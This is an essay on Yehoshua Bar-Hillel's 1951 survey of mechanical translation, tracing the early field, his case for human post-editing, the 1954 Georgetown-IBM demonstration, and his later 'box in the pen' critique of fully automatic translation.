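# Bar-Hillel's 1951 survey of mechanical translation and how its expectations turned out

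## How the survey came to be written

Machine translation (MT) is the use of machines to translate text from one natural language into another. Researchers took it up in the late 1940s, soon after the first electronic computers, and for some years called it mechanical translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the first general survey of their work, *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951). In its nine pages, he forecast that a machine would not translate accurately on its own in the foreseeable future, but that a machine working with a human editor might well compete with a human translator in time and accuracy.

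Bar-Hillel came to mechanical translation from philosophy. He grew up in Berlin, took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and went to Chicago in 1950 to work with the logician Rudolf Carnap. In *Mechanical Translation*, a conference address, Bar-Hillel (1952) explained that he was drawn to the subject by the question of how far linguists can study a language without taking meanings into account. A translating machine raises the same question in practice, because it has to operate on expressions it does not understand.

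In May 1951 MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics gave Bar-Hillel a post. According to Hutchins's short history of the field's early years, *First Steps in Mechanical Translation*, the laboratory wanted him to find out what mechanical translation could do and to plan further work. That October he toured the few American sites working on it. In a 1975 encyclopedia article, *Machine Translation*, his MIT colleague William Locke described him as the first full-time worker in the field. Bar-Hillel insisted afterwards that MIT had hired him to review the prospects and make recommendations, not to do research, as Hutchins notes in *Looking back to 1952* (1997). The distinction can't have been very sharp, since the survey lists his own research on high-accuracy translation among the work in progress.

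### Why anyone wanted a translating machine

The practical case for mechanical translation began with science. Few English-speaking chemists could read a Russian paper. In the survey, Bar-Hillel described a "log jam" in scientific translation that meant results reached research workers late or not at all, at a cost that "might well run into millions of dollars yearly". He gave no source for the sum and admitted that one could hardly estimate it.

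Governments wanted mechanical translation for a different purpose, to scan the newspapers, journals and propaganda leaflets of "actual or potential enemies". In his 1952 address Bar-Hillel put the Chinese, Russian and Korean output connected with the Korean War at around a million words a day. He also cited the load of the United Nations translation service, which was about 175,000 pages a year and growing. An intelligence analyst may accept a rough translation to get it the same day, whereas a chemist needs an accurate one and can wait a little for it. Bar-Hillel expected a good method for either purpose to help with the other, because one can usually trade accuracy for speed.

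Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, held that there was no shortage of translators outside specialised fields, apparently because people gave translators only as much work as the supply could handle (Reynolds 1954, *The Conference on Mechanical Translation*). He thought the machine would be useful for specialised material that nobody was translating. For scientific papers, this is much the same problem as Bar-Hillel's log jam.

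### The field in 1951

Research on mechanical translation in the United States started with a memorandum by Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver had been considering translation by computer since about 1945. In March 1947 he suggested it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any such scheme. Weaver nevertheless circulated the memorandum, *Translation* (1949), in July 1949. He admitted some worry about "the probable naivete of the ideas here presented". *Translation* proposed four approaches, including using a word's neighbours to determine its meaning. Locke reports that Weaver sent it to some 200 acquaintances, while Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, puts the number at some 30. One recipient answered "Rubbish", but Vannevar Bush,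 president of the Carnegie Institution, thought the job could be done.

A handful of readers set to work:

- Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington in Seattle, had written 51 pages by January 1950, proposing that people edit the text before and after the machine handled it.
- Abraham Kaplan, at the RAND Corporation in California, measured how much context a reader needs to pick out the right meaning of a word.
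- Victor Oswald, a professor of German at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), worked with Stuart Fletcher on procedures for untangling German sentence structure. Their 1951 article was the first on MT in a journal. Their colleague William Bull studied word frequencies.

In Britain, Andrew Booth of Birkbeck College, London, and the plant geneticist Richard Richens had begun work on mechanical translation before Weaver's memorandum. Their scheme was to look up the stems and endings of words in a mechanical dictionary.

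The researchers working on mechanical translation had very little money. W. F. Loomis collected their reports for Weaver and summarized them in a memorandum, *Mechanical Translation*, in January 1951. Formal work on the Los Angeles project had stopped in September 1950, when the funds ran out, and RAND had no money for the subject either. One of Loomis's correspondents described the Los Angeles researchers as "starving and almost limited by the supply of paper and pencil". Bull was asking for $2,000, enough to pay an assistant for eight months. The computer that the Los Angeles group hoped to use, the SWAC, had an internal memory of 256 "words" (coded units, not dictionary entries), though its owners were enlarging it.

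Hutchins is definite that no computer had yet translated anything, and says the British experiments used punched-card equipment. But Reifler (1952), in *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation*, credits Booth and Richens with translation experiments programmed on a computer in London, and a second Loomis digest, *Present Interest in Mechanical Translation* (1951), mentions two places that had "partially applied" translation problems to computing machines. Hutchins is probably right, because the most specific report Loomis had received from England was that Richens had run a tabulating machine, which printed several equivalents for each word. In Los Angeles, Oswald and Fletcher wrote their procedures with the SWAC in mind, but nobody ran them on it. The first public demonstration of a translation program was in January 1954.

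Bar-Hillel later put numbers on all this. In June 1952, he estimated, he was probably the only person in the world giving MT more than half of his working time. Converted to full-time workers, the whole field came to not much more than three people, and its spending for the year to not much more than ten thousand dollars. These figures come from Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, his second survey, where he set them against the state of things at the end of 1958:

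| | 1952 | 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents | about 3 | 200 to 250 |
| Spending in the year | about $10,000 | about $3 million |

Spending had thus grown about 300-fold, and the workforce 70- or 80-fold. The later figures are rough. Those for the United States, about 150 people working full or part time on a budget of $1.5 million, come from an unofficial estimate. Bar-Hillel had no comparable count for the Soviet Union, only a report that 347 people had attended a conference in Moscow in May 1958. But even an error of a factor of two would hardly change the comparison. When he made his forecasts, his evidence was a few paper studies, some punched-card trials that he knew mostly secondhand, and his own small experiments.

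### Date, circulation and the 1952 conference

Bibliographies date the survey to 1951 because it appeared in that year's volume of the journal *American Documentation*, but Bar-Hillel wrote it slightly later. It covers results "up to the end of 1951", and in *Machine Translation* (1953), a summary for engineers, he says that he prepared the report in January 1952 and that it circulated widely in mimeograph, the cheap stencil copying of the time. The journal issue came out only in 1953. The bibliography in the first number of the field's own journal, *Mechanical Translation* (1954), lists the survey as "1951 (appeared 1953)". Bar-Hillel reprinted it in his 1964 collection *Language and Information* as "The State of Machine Translation in 1951".

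Bar-Hillel seems to have changed little in the January 1952 text before it was printed. In the printed version he still says that Reifler had undertaken no further research, although Reifler had added six numbered studies to his series by October 1952. The forecasts are therefore best dated to January 1952, and they were at least a year old when they appeared in the journal.

Bar-Hillel called his survey "the first synopsis of the various approaches to machine translation", and Hutchins agrees that it was the first general overview. The 1954 bibliography supports this. Victor Yngve, who compiled it and tried to make it complete, lists only five earlier items: Weaver's memorandum, two papers by Reifler, Kaplan's study, and the article by Oswald and Fletcher. Each of these writers mainly presented his own ideas or results. The closest alternative is the Loomis digest of March 1951, which Yngve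 left out, but Loomis mostly listed who was active and who was interested, and did not compare their methods as Bar-Hillel did. Bar-Hillel's coverage was uneven, though. He had visited only American sites, and he reported that he could get no further information about Booth and Richens, though he judged that "to all appearances" they had no important new results.

Participants in the first conference on MT received the survey beforehand as background, together with Weaver's memorandum and the Loomis digest. Bar-Hillel organised the conference, which was held at MIT from 17 to 20 June 1952 with Rockefeller money. Of the eighteen participants, seven worked at MIT and only Booth came from an institution outside the United States. For most of the others, it was the first chance to meet the people whose work Bar-Hillel had described. Over four days they discussed human editing before and after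 machine translation, word-by-word translation, grammar, specialised glossaries, and the cost of computer memory.

Craig Reynolds, an engineer from IBM, noticed that in the opening session the engineers dwelt on the engineering difficulties, the linguists on the linguistic ones, and the psychologists and philosophers on their own. Yet each group agreed, he wrote, that if the other two did their work, adequate machine translation could follow in the near future. Dostert arrived sceptical but changed his mind during the week. Reifler left with the impression that mechanisation was "now a distinct possibility" for certain kinds of text. The mood was hopeful, although nobody at the meeting could show a working translation program. Bar-Hillel had tried to temper that hope in his opening address by ruling out, in general, fully automatic translation with a single output, even for scientific texts.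 The organisers meant to publish the papers but lacked the funds, so the survey remained for some time one of the few accounts of the field that an outsider could find in print.

### The terms of the survey

Translation turns a text in the source language into a text in the target language. In the survey, Bar-Hillel still called the source language the "foreign language", but by the June conference he was using the modern term.

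Bar-Hillel's main distinction is between pure MT, in which no person intervenes between feeding in the text and reading the output, and mixed MT, in which a machine and one or more people share the work. He wanted the human partner in mixed MT to work at the beginning or end of the process, or both, but preferably not in the middle, in keeping with how people then ran electronic computers. He also wanted that partner to need only one of the two languages, because bilingual experts were scarce and a machine that kept one busy all day would not ease the shortage.

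He named three kinds of human partner. Suppose that the text is a Russian chemistry paper and the target language is English.

- The pre-editor knows Russian and prepares the paper before the machine handles it, for instance by rearranging its sentences into an English word order.
- The post-editor knows English and turns the machine's output into a finished translation, without needing any Russian. In his 1952 address Bar-Hillel added that this person must also be an expert in the topic, here chemistry.
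- The bilingual editor knows both languages and handles only what the machine and the other editors cannot.

Bar-Hillel took some care to show why the third role need not be a step back to ordinary translation, though it looks like one. The arrangement would plainly be worth having if a bilingual chemist, helped by colleagues who each knew only one of the two languages, could get fifty important Russian papers (a hypothetical figure) translated in the time he would need to translate one alone.

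All of these people are there to deal with ambiguity, which Bar-Hillel divides into two kinds. Grammatical ambiguity is uncertainty about a word's form or its role in the sentence. The German word *lieben* can be an infinitive ("to love"), a present-tense plural ("we love", "they love"), or a form of the adjective *lieb* ("dear"), as in *die lieben Kinder*, "the dear children". A machine that looks the word up in a dictionary finds all of these. Even a word with a single entry can have an uncertain role. *Die Menge*, "the crowd", has the same form as a subject and as an object. A human reader usually settles such cases without noticing them, but a machine needs rules that somebody has to write.

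Semantic ambiguity is uncertainty about which of a word's meanings the writer intends. The German word *Hahn* can mean a cock, the hammer of a gun, or a faucet. It is a noun in all three senses, so the reader has to know what the passage is about to tell which is meant. Bar-Hillel thought it natural to leave grammatical ambiguities to a pre-editor and semantic ones to a post-editor. Reifler wanted the pre-editor to settle both, for example by writing a small "2" beside *Hahn* wherever the text was about weapons.

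## What the survey argued

Bar-Hillel began with pure MT and ruled it out wherever a translation has to be accurate. He could think of only two ways for a machine to tell which sense of a word such as *Hahn* the writer intends. It could store the relative frequencies of all sequences of two words, three words and so on, which would show which words usually accompany each meaning. Or it could have a "learning" organ and pick up the distinctions from experience.

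In his 1951 survey, Bar-Hillel estimated that German had more than a million words in actual use. Two-word sequences alone would probably number in the billions, and no linguist knew their frequencies. Learning machines were still at a "rudimentary stage". In his 1953 summary for engineers, he estimated that accurate translation without human help would require trillions of bits of storage, programs that learn, or a combination of the two.

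Reifler thought the storage figure was misleading. In his conference report, printed in *Mechanical Translation* (1954), he pointed out that a machine needs to store contexts only for words whose translation changes with the context. The German *kaufen*, for example, means "to buy" in any context. This is a fair reply, since Bar-Hillel had estimated the storage for a complete table, and a partial one would still settle many cases. But nobody had measured how many difficult words would remain, and Reifler meant to leave those to an editor, so he was not really defending pure MT.

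Bar-Hillel never said how long the "foreseeable future" was, and his later remarks don't settle it. In *Some Linguistic Problems Connected with Machine Translation* (1953), he noted that existing machines had no "semantic organ" but said this would change "in the not too distant future". In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he guessed that machines as complex as a human being would take millennia. The two statements are compatible, because a machine might handle some meanings without matching a person, but they suggest he was more certain that the obstacle existed than of how long it would last.

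Bar-Hillel did not entirely dismiss rough output. A trained reader might be able to work out what a passage was about, depending on the two languages and the method, but he thought it would take extensive experiments to find out.

### Dividing the work

Bar-Hillel argued that accurate translation required a person to take part, and he pointed out that the more this person does, the simpler the machine can be. He also preferred that the person work at the start or end of the process and need to know only one of the two languages. He called the second preference "perhaps most important".

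The language rule limits how simple the machine can be. The machine has to untangle German grammar for a post-editor who knows no German. A pre-editor who knows no English can untangle the grammar but has no direct way to choose among English equivalents, so Reifler proposed a special dictionary for this. Bar-Hillel gave most of his attention to the post-editor, whose task looks impossible at first sight.

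### The post-editor's choice

Suppose a German sentence has 25 words and the dictionary gives two English equivalents for each, which Bar-Hillel called a very conservative estimate. There are then 2^25, or about 33.5 million, candidate English sentences. For a sentence of 60 words there are 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18. Reifler had despaired at numbers like these and turned from post-editing to pre-editing.

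Bar-Hillel replied with an example. His appendix gives the output of an imaginary German-English machine for a 30-word sentence about electron microscopes. The machine has already sorted out the grammar and put the words into English order, and the post-editor must choose one expression from each column. The opening clause looks like this, with the German added as a heading:

| Wenn | ein | modernes | Elektronen­übermikroskop | wird | beurteilt | hinsichtlich | seiner | optischen | Leistungs­fähigkeit |
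|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if | a | modern | electron super microscope | be | judge | with regard to | its | optical | capacity |
| when | | new | | | estimate | | his | | efficiency |
| whenever | | fashionable | | | criticize | | her | | ability to perform |
| though | | | | | interpret | | | | productive power |
| | | | | | understand | | | | |
| | | | | | review | | | | |

Grammatical tags mark "be" as present tense and "judge" as a past participle for the post-editor. This first clause allows 4 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 864 combinations. The middle clause allows 240 and the last one 72,576, partly because the German *Form* can be translated as form, shape, cut, size, usage, mold or frame. The product is 15,049,359,360 possible English sentences.

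Yet most readers will get through the columns in a minute or two. The sense is roughly that when people judge a modern electron microscope by its optical capacity, the main question is almost always how small a detail it can show faithfully. The number of possible combinations is the product of the choices in each column, but the reader only has to consider 70 expressions, spread over the 19 of the 30 columns that offer a choice. Bar-Hillel argued that a reader can usually settle a word by looking at just one other column nearby. For example, a reader who sees that the description is of a microscope can reject "fashionable" in favour of "modern" and "his" in favour of "its".

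For support he turned to Kaplan's work at RAND. Kaplan (1955), in *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context*, a reprint of the 1950 report, took 140 nouns, verbs and adjectives from ten English books on mathematics and its applications. Each word came with a list of ten senses, of which 5.6 on average were genuine and the rest false. Seven people, whom Kaplan called "translators" although they translated nothing, marked the senses that each word could have in isolation. They then marked the senses it could have in one of seven contexts, ranging from a single neighbouring word to the whole sentence. Kaplan divided the number of senses a person accepted in context by the number the same person had accepted without it:

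| Context shown | All seven readers | Three most accurate | Three least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word before | 75% | 59% | 109% |
| One word after | 57% | 51% | 67% |
| Two words after | 56% | 52% | 63% |
| Two words before | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| One word on each side | 47% | 46% | 58% |
| Whole sentence | 47% | 26% | 76% |
| Two words on each side | 44% | 36% | 60% |

Two words on each side thus removed about as much ambiguity as the whole sentence did, and Bar-Hillel cited this result. He suspected that the reduction came from one informative neighbouring word and did not accumulate word by word. Kaplan's figures are consistent with that idea but do not prove it. Contexts with at least one content word left 45.6 percent of the senses, while contexts made up only of words like "the" and "of" left 61.3 percent.

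Kaplan's experiment supports Bar-Hillel less well than he implied. The most accurate readers are surely the better model for an expert post-editor, and the whole sentence helped them noticeably more than the four nearest words did. Even under the best conditions, readers were left with about one and a half or two senses out of five and a half. Kaplan also had no standard for the correct sense of a word in context, so he could count the senses readers kept but not check whether they had kept the right one. His readers saw ordinary English around each word, whereas a post-editor sees more columns of possible translations. Bar-Hillel claimed only that the study "partially" explained the post-editor's success, which seems about right.

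The main evidence therefore had to be his own test, which he barely described. In the survey he wrote that he had "been able to show experimentally" that the task was rather easy. In 1953 Bar-Hillel described the sample output as "tested on a small scale" and "fairly satisfactory". He does not give the number of readers or sentences, the time they took, or the mistakes they made. His conference paper on post-editing might have included more detail, but Hutchins (1997) could not trace a copy, and the summary by Reynolds contains no results. Readers of the survey could at least try the appendix themselves. Bar-Hillel suggested comparing their English with someone else's translation, or translating it back into German and comparing that with the original.

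One sentence is a small sample, and this one is easier to read than a real machine's output would have been, because it gives a single equivalent for most prepositions. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* Bar-Hillel mentions that *auf* had about thirty equivalents, of which he printed one "by special convention". His 1953 article gives a harder example, produced by a dictionary with no grammatical analysis, in which *verschiedenen* ("different") might also mean "deceased". He still expected most readers to come close to the meaning, but he conceded that sentences of sixty or seventy words might burden them too much for any practical purpose.

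Bar-Hillel came to think that columns that made sense but gave the wrong meaning were more dangerous than columns that made no sense. A post-editor who sees nonsense can consult someone who knows the source language, but has no reason to ask about a plausible mistranslation. In 1954 he called such errors "outright dangerous" if the context could not expose them.

In January 1952, before his later reservations, Bar-Hillel concluded that a post-editor would need only a fraction of the time a bilingual expert would take. If the machine could do its part in no more time than a human translator needed for the whole job, the machine and post-editor together might well compete on speed and accuracy. He was less sure about cost, but some customers would pay extra, and he expected labour to become more expensive while assembly lines and the transistor made machines cheaper.

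### What the machine would have to do

The easy choice in the appendix depends on a machine that has already dealt with the German grammar. Bar-Hillel listed three operations as the minimum:

1. Analyse each word into its stem and its grammatical form. From *ging* ("went") the machine would get *gehen* ("to go"), past tense, singular, first or third person.
2. Group the words into small syntactic units, using these forms and, in most languages, the word order.
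3. Transform the sentence into a logically equivalent one and put its parts into a standard order for the target language. In the appendix, *beurteilt wird* moves from the end of its clause to a place just after the subject, where English has its verb.

To carry out the grouping, the machine would need an operational syntax, a grammar written as a fixed sequence of instructions. No language had one. Bar-Hillel compared the linguist to a student who knows the properties of every chemical substance but has never learned how to analyse an unknown mixture, and so would not know what to do first. Chemists had therefore written special manuals in which the result of each test determines the next, and linguists would have to do the same. In his 1953 paper on linguistic problems, Bar-Hillel stated the distinction more exactly, saying that an ordinary grammar enables someone to build correct sentences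 but gives no procedure for analysing a given sentence.

Parts of such a procedure already existed for German. Oswald and Fletcher had written routines for particular ambiguities but had not joined them into one sequence. C. V. Pollard, of the University of Texas, taught students to translate German with 11 rules applied in order, but the students could also rely on their understanding of the text. In *Operational Grammar*, a talk at the June conference, Bar-Hillel (1952) sketched how a machine might start from Pollard's rules. The machine counts the commas in the sentence. If there are none, it checks whether the last word is a noun, and if so it looks for a participial construction. If there is no such construction, it can keep the German word order, which will then usually match the English.

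In the same talk, Bar-Hillel described a more general method based on the work of the Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz. Each word gets a category showing what it can combine with. A name such as *Paul* is n, for nominal, and a complete sentence is s. The verb *lied* is s/(n), meaning that it forms a sentence with a nominal on its left; square brackets instead of parentheses would mean on its right. In "John thought that Paul lied", the machine's word list allows four categories for *thought* and three for *that*, giving 12 combinations. The machine tries each one, replacing neighbouring categories with the category they form together, and keeps any combination that reduces to a single s.

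Two analyses of "John thought that Paul lied" survive. If *that* is n/[s], it turns the sentence "Paul lied" into a nominal, naming what John thought. If *that* is n/[n], it attaches only to *Paul*, as in "that Paul, not this one", and the sentence reads: John thought, "That Paul lied." The machine prints both analyses, and the post-editor discards the odd one. A thirty-word sentence might take hundreds of thousands of such matchings, but at 15 microseconds each, 100,000 take a second and a half.

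Bar-Hillel thought that a good linguist with a few assistants could write a provisional system for German, English or Russian "within a year or two". Oswald called this unduly optimistic, having given up his own work on German because the problems multiplied faster than he could handle them. Bull had spent eight years and about $25,000 to cover roughly 60 percent of Spanish, and estimated that a proper staff would need four more years. Only Reifler agreed with Bar-Hillel. Oswald's and Bull's doubts carry more weight because they had tried the work themselves. Hutchins judges that the participants in general "grossly underestimated" the difficulty of formalising language for a computer.

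### Why 90 percent of the words is not enough

The number of word forms made word analysis difficult. Bar-Hillel estimated that German had between one and two million, including potential forms as well as those in use, and the machine had to find any one of them within tenths of a second. No affordable storage device could do this. The Los Angeles group had turned to counting word frequencies, apparently hoping to manage with a smaller device.

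Bar-Hillel thought many people were plainly wrong to conclude that an intelligent editor could guess the words missing from a machine's small vocabulary. He agreed that with 10,000 well-chosen entries a machine could translate more than 90 percent of the words in an average German text, because a few words make up most of any text. But the missing words would be the rare ones, which are hard to predict precisely because they carry so much of the information. An editor would lose time over these gaps, and "probably in the most decisive places" could not fill them at all.

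If each word has a 90 percent chance of being in the store, independently of the others, the chance that a 25-word sentence has no missing words is 0.9^25, or about 7 percent. The average sentence of that length would lack two or three words. At 95 percent coverage, 28 percent of such sentences would be complete, and completing half of them would require a little over 97 percent. Rare words tend to cluster in real texts, so the true share of complete sentences is probably higher, but the incomplete ones would then lack more words on average.

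Bull made much the same argument at the 1952 conference. According to *Mechanical Translation*, he said that no method could find a limited vocabulary covering a predictable share of "the content (not the volume)" of mixed material. Oswald had more encouraging results from German papers on brain surgery, where, according to Hutchins, knowing 80 percent of an article's technical words was enough to make sense of it. But making sense of an article is a lower standard than translating it accurately, and brain surgeons use an unusually narrow vocabulary. Still, by 1954 Bar-Hillel was recommending specialised glossaries while storage remained scarce.

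Bar-Hillel concluded that mechanical translation would need a huge store, unless a pre-editor took over the grammar or a bilingual expert dealt with the rare words. He saw no reason to doubt that engineers would build one with magnetic, electronic or photoelectric devices, since other fields needed large stores too. A machine with enough storage could look up the analysis of every word form. A machine with less could strip off the endings and look up the stems. In 1954 he estimated that this would reduce two million German forms to some 500,000 stems and about a hundred suffixes.

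### Cheaper and narrower schemes

The cheapest arrangement avoids most of these difficulties by using all three human partners. Bar-Hillel thought that existing machinery could do the rest, taking no more time or money than a good bilingual translator working alone. He considered the scheme "almost trivial" in theory, but it would spare the scarce bilingual experts most of their work. The Los Angeles frequency counts might even be useful here, for identifying constructions too rare to be worth programming.

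Another way to make the task easier is to restrict the language. Pilots and meteorologists already used codes with so few permitted messages that a machine could translate whole sentences at a time. Bar-Hillel imagined a richer code for air traffic, with one machine translating from the pilot's language into the code and another from the code into the controller's language. He saw more promise in abstracts of technical papers, whose writers could agree to use only a limited set of sentence patterns.

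General MT, Reifler's name for translation from any language into any other, was at the other extreme. It would need a universal grammar or an artificial language for exchange, and earlier attempts at either had failed completely. Bar-Hillel blamed metaphysical preconceptions, Aristotelian logic and ignorance of languages far from Europe. He hoped mathematical logic and modern linguistics would do better, particularly if Ajdukiewicz's methods were combined with those of the American linguist Zellig Harris. But he thought this was a long-term project, and that work on particular pairs of languages should not wait for it.

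### Six tasks and a deadline

Bar-Hillel ended the survey with a programme of work, divided so that separate groups could take up the parts:

1. Compile a word index for each language, giving the stem and grammatical form of every word.
2. Build a large permanent store, fast enough for the machine to use the index.
3. Construct a mechanical bilingual dictionary of stems, which would have to differ radically from ordinary dictionaries.
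4. Write an operational syntax for each language, complete enough to analyse every sentence.
5. Compare by experiment the speed, accuracy and cost of the different partnerships between people and machines.
6. Construct several universal grammars and compare their efficiency in translation.

Bar-Hillel thought machine translation depended on completing most of these tasks, and he wanted a central body to coordinate the groups. He also warned that the equipment would pay for itself only if it was used full-time and on a large scale.

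The survey set no dates, but in his 1953 summary Bar-Hillel was "convinced that within a decade, at most", there would be "substantial achievements toward machine translation", although no current project was large enough to ensure rapid progress. Almost any progress could count as an achievement "toward" the goal, but in 1954 he named the result that he thought would convince a sceptic. A genuine partnership of people and a machine would have to produce a satisfactory translation of a long article with fewer hours of human work or with less skilled work.

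## Could a machine translate well without a human editor?

The best argument for pure MT predates the survey and comes from Weaver's 1949 memorandum. Weaver reasoned that a reader who can see enough words on either side of a word can tell which meaning the writer intends. He thought this had to be true because anyone who has read a whole book knows what its middle word means, provided the author wrote clearly enough to communicate. The practical question was how few words would be enough. Kaplan's experiment suggested that two on each side might do nearly as well as the whole sentence. If Weaver was right, pure MT mainly needed more storage and faster machines, and engineers were likely to provide both.

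Hutchins finds that the participants at the 1952 conference apparently all shared Bar-Hillel's caution, expecting raw machine output to stay poor for a long time and post-editing to be essential. He dates the high hopes for full automation to the following years. Bar-Hillel remembered it differently, writing in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) that the field had divided "almost from the start" over whether full automation was a reasonable goal, and that "many of us" had once had such hopes. The conference papers are probably better evidence, since he was writing from memory ten years later.

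### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Dostert left the conference believing that a small working experiment would help the field more than further theory. He approached a friend, Thomas J. Watson of IBM. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences in Roman letters, and the machine printed English such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front pages the next day.

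The program described in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) had six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and numerical codes that determined which rule the machine applied. One rule reversed the order of two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". Another chose between two equivalents by checking the code on the next entry. For example, the machine translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" if the ending was *-a* and as "coal" if it was *-ya*.

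Hutchins points out that *ugl-*, which newspapers and magazines picked out to show how the machine handled ambiguity, is the stem of two separate Russian words. Their endings differ, so the spelling shows which one is meant. Spelling could not resolve the ambiguity of a word like *Hahn*. The program did choose between translations of some prepositions, but it had at most two for each.

Dostert and the Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin had chosen the sentences to illustrate a few grammatical problems and give some idea of what might become possible. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, and about twenty were on other subjects. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 of them, many of which repeat one pattern with different nouns, such as "iron is obtained from ore" and "gasoline is obtained from crude oil". None of the Russian sentences was a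 question or had a negative particle or a subordinate clause. The rules used only neighbouring items, and the dictionary gave only translations that sounded natural in the chosen sentences.

The program produced the translations by its rules, so the demonstration was not a fraud. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. For the other subjects, Hutchins concludes that Garvin had designed the entries and codes specifically for the demonstration, and that nobody could have extended them to cover the language in general.

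The forecasts went far beyond what the experiment had shown. Dostert called it a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and admitted that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he predicted that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be "an accomplished fact". He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within three to five years. The *New York Herald Tribune* said the machine would one day be able to interpret "taxied" and "apron" correctly in a sentence about a woman who parks her plane and goes home to do housework. Hutchins thinks the reporter made this prediction himself, since no other newspaper printed it.

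A year later Dostert claimed that the experiment had not confirmed any need for editing before or after the machine's work. The experiment could hardly have confirmed such a need, because the people who wrote the dictionary already knew which sentences the machine would translate. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in June 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

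### Yngve at MIT and Lukjanow at Georgetown

Victor Yngve, who took over Bar-Hillel's work at MIT in July 1953, had a more serious plan for pure MT. His group held that good machine translation required a complete syntactic and semantic analysis of both languages, and it set out to provide one. It relied on the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had argued that grouping neighbouring words into phrases does not account for every sentence, and that some sentences are better described as transformations of simpler ones. For example, "Paul thought that John slept soundly" combines "Paul thought this" with "John slept soundly", and a further transformation drops "that".

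Bar-Hillel accepted Chomsky's argument, although it counted against his own 1952 method, which used only the grouping of neighbouring words. In his 1960 survey, he wrote that the argument explained why most earlier attempts to mechanise grammar could not have succeeded completely. He doubted that Yngve's group could turn Chomsky's ideas into a working procedure for analysing sentences, because linguists had not yet worked out the transformations of any language.

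Yngve wrote cautiously that some people in the field believed fully automatic translation would "eventually" be possible. He gave no deadline, so slow progress could not prove him wrong. But it is hard to credit his group with much progress towards translation, because the group was reluctant to publish incomplete results and outsiders knew little about what it had achieved.

One of the four research groups at Georgetown, led by Ariadne Lukjanow, said that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian into English was attainable in the near future. Her program for Russian chemical texts read each sentence once from left to right and sorted the Russian words into about 300 classes of meaning. Bar-Hillel called the group's goal FAHQT. In his 1951 survey he had called it pure MT, with the quality of an experienced human translator as the standard.

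In early 1959 Bar-Hillel knew of one recent demonstration of machine translation. Most of the material was text whose vocabulary and structure the group running it had already prepared for the machine. When the machine received a text with only the vocabulary prepared, the output was far from high quality, sometimes ungrammatical, and contained one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel had not been there and knew little Russian, so he relied on someone who had compared the output with the original.

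Bar-Hillel proposed two fair ways to test such a claim. An outside body could choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the machine's output with a qualified translator's, or the group could publish the whole program. Lukjanow's group had done neither, and the only document available from her was 13 pages long and revealed little. Bar-Hillel was sure that within a week of publication anyone who took the trouble could find a Russian chemical sentence that her program would get wrong. His secondhand report does not prove that her method failed, but it was her claim to support, and she had not offered the evidence to do so.

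Optimism had spread beyond these two groups. Even Reifler, once the chief advocate of human editing, now believed that it would "not be very long" before researchers solved the remaining linguistic problems for several important languages.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel responded to all these hopes with a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues, and John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where children play. Any reader of English knows at once that the box was in a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

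The reader can tell which kind of pen is meant by knowing how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Neither the sentence, the rest of the story, nor a dictionary gives the sizes. Bar-Hillel thought this exposed the mistake in Weaver's argument. Enough context settles the meaning of a word only for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to the text. A machine given more of the text would still lack that knowledge.

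Some researchers wanted the machine to choose a word's meaning with a thesaurus, by checking which related words were nearby. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the word *inkstand* correctly suggests a writing pen, which is *plume* in French. In "The inkstand was in the pen", it suggests *plume* again, but wrongly. The two sentences contain exactly the same words, so no method that only looks at which words are present can tell them apart. This proof applies only to methods of that kind.

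Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, he argued. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all.

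This is the weakest step in the argument. If a person can infer the facts instead of storing them, a machine that can do the same isn't limited by their infinite number. Bar-Hillel granted that such a machine was imaginable. His remaining objection was that nobody had seriously proposed how to make a machine draw the right inferences in the right circumstances, which was a good reason to expect no success soon but not to rule out every imaginable program.

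He also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that an entire scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occurred sometimes, he argued, anyone who promised a qualified translator's quality would have to employ a post-editor. This argument fits badly with his own standard, the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. By that standard, a machine that failed on a rare sentence about a playpen could still be good enough if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere.

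His other argument applies to ordinary sentences. A twenty-word Russian scientific sentence has a few tens of thousands of possible translations if its words have two English renderings each on average and seven or eight of them have only one. If a program settles all but four of the words and leaves three renderings for each of those, the number of translations falls to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the program seems to have done more than 99 percent of the work. But about a third of the twelve or thirteen words that were originally ambiguous still are, and they are the hardest ones.

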